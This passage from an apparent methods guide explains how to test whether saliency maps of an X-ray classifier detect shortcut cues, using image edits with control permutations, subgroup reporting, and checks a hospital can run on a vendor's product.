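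4. Edit the real X-rays and run the real network again, with removals, insertions and control edits as in the earlier test of a text marker. If 3 of 999 control edits change the output at least as much as the tag does, the p-value is $(3 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.004$. The change also has to reach the threshold from step 1, because a tiny effect can be statistically significant. If the map and the edit disagree about the tag, believe the edit, provided that the controls behaved as expected.

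5. Report the failures along with the successes. They include cues that had no effect, maps that highlighted the marker for the wrong network, and X-rays on which two methods disagreed. Give results for different groups of patients, with a suitable baseline for each. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) points out that every localisation score has a chance level, so a raw difference between groups can come from the size of the lesions instead of the quality of the maps.

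A hospital that buys a finished product usually cannot retrain it, so it would have to ask the vendor for the results of step 3. It can do step 4 itself, because that step needs only the network's outputs. If the maps fail the planted-marker test, the hospital should stop using them to look for shortcuts, but it can still test suspected cues by editing the X-rays.
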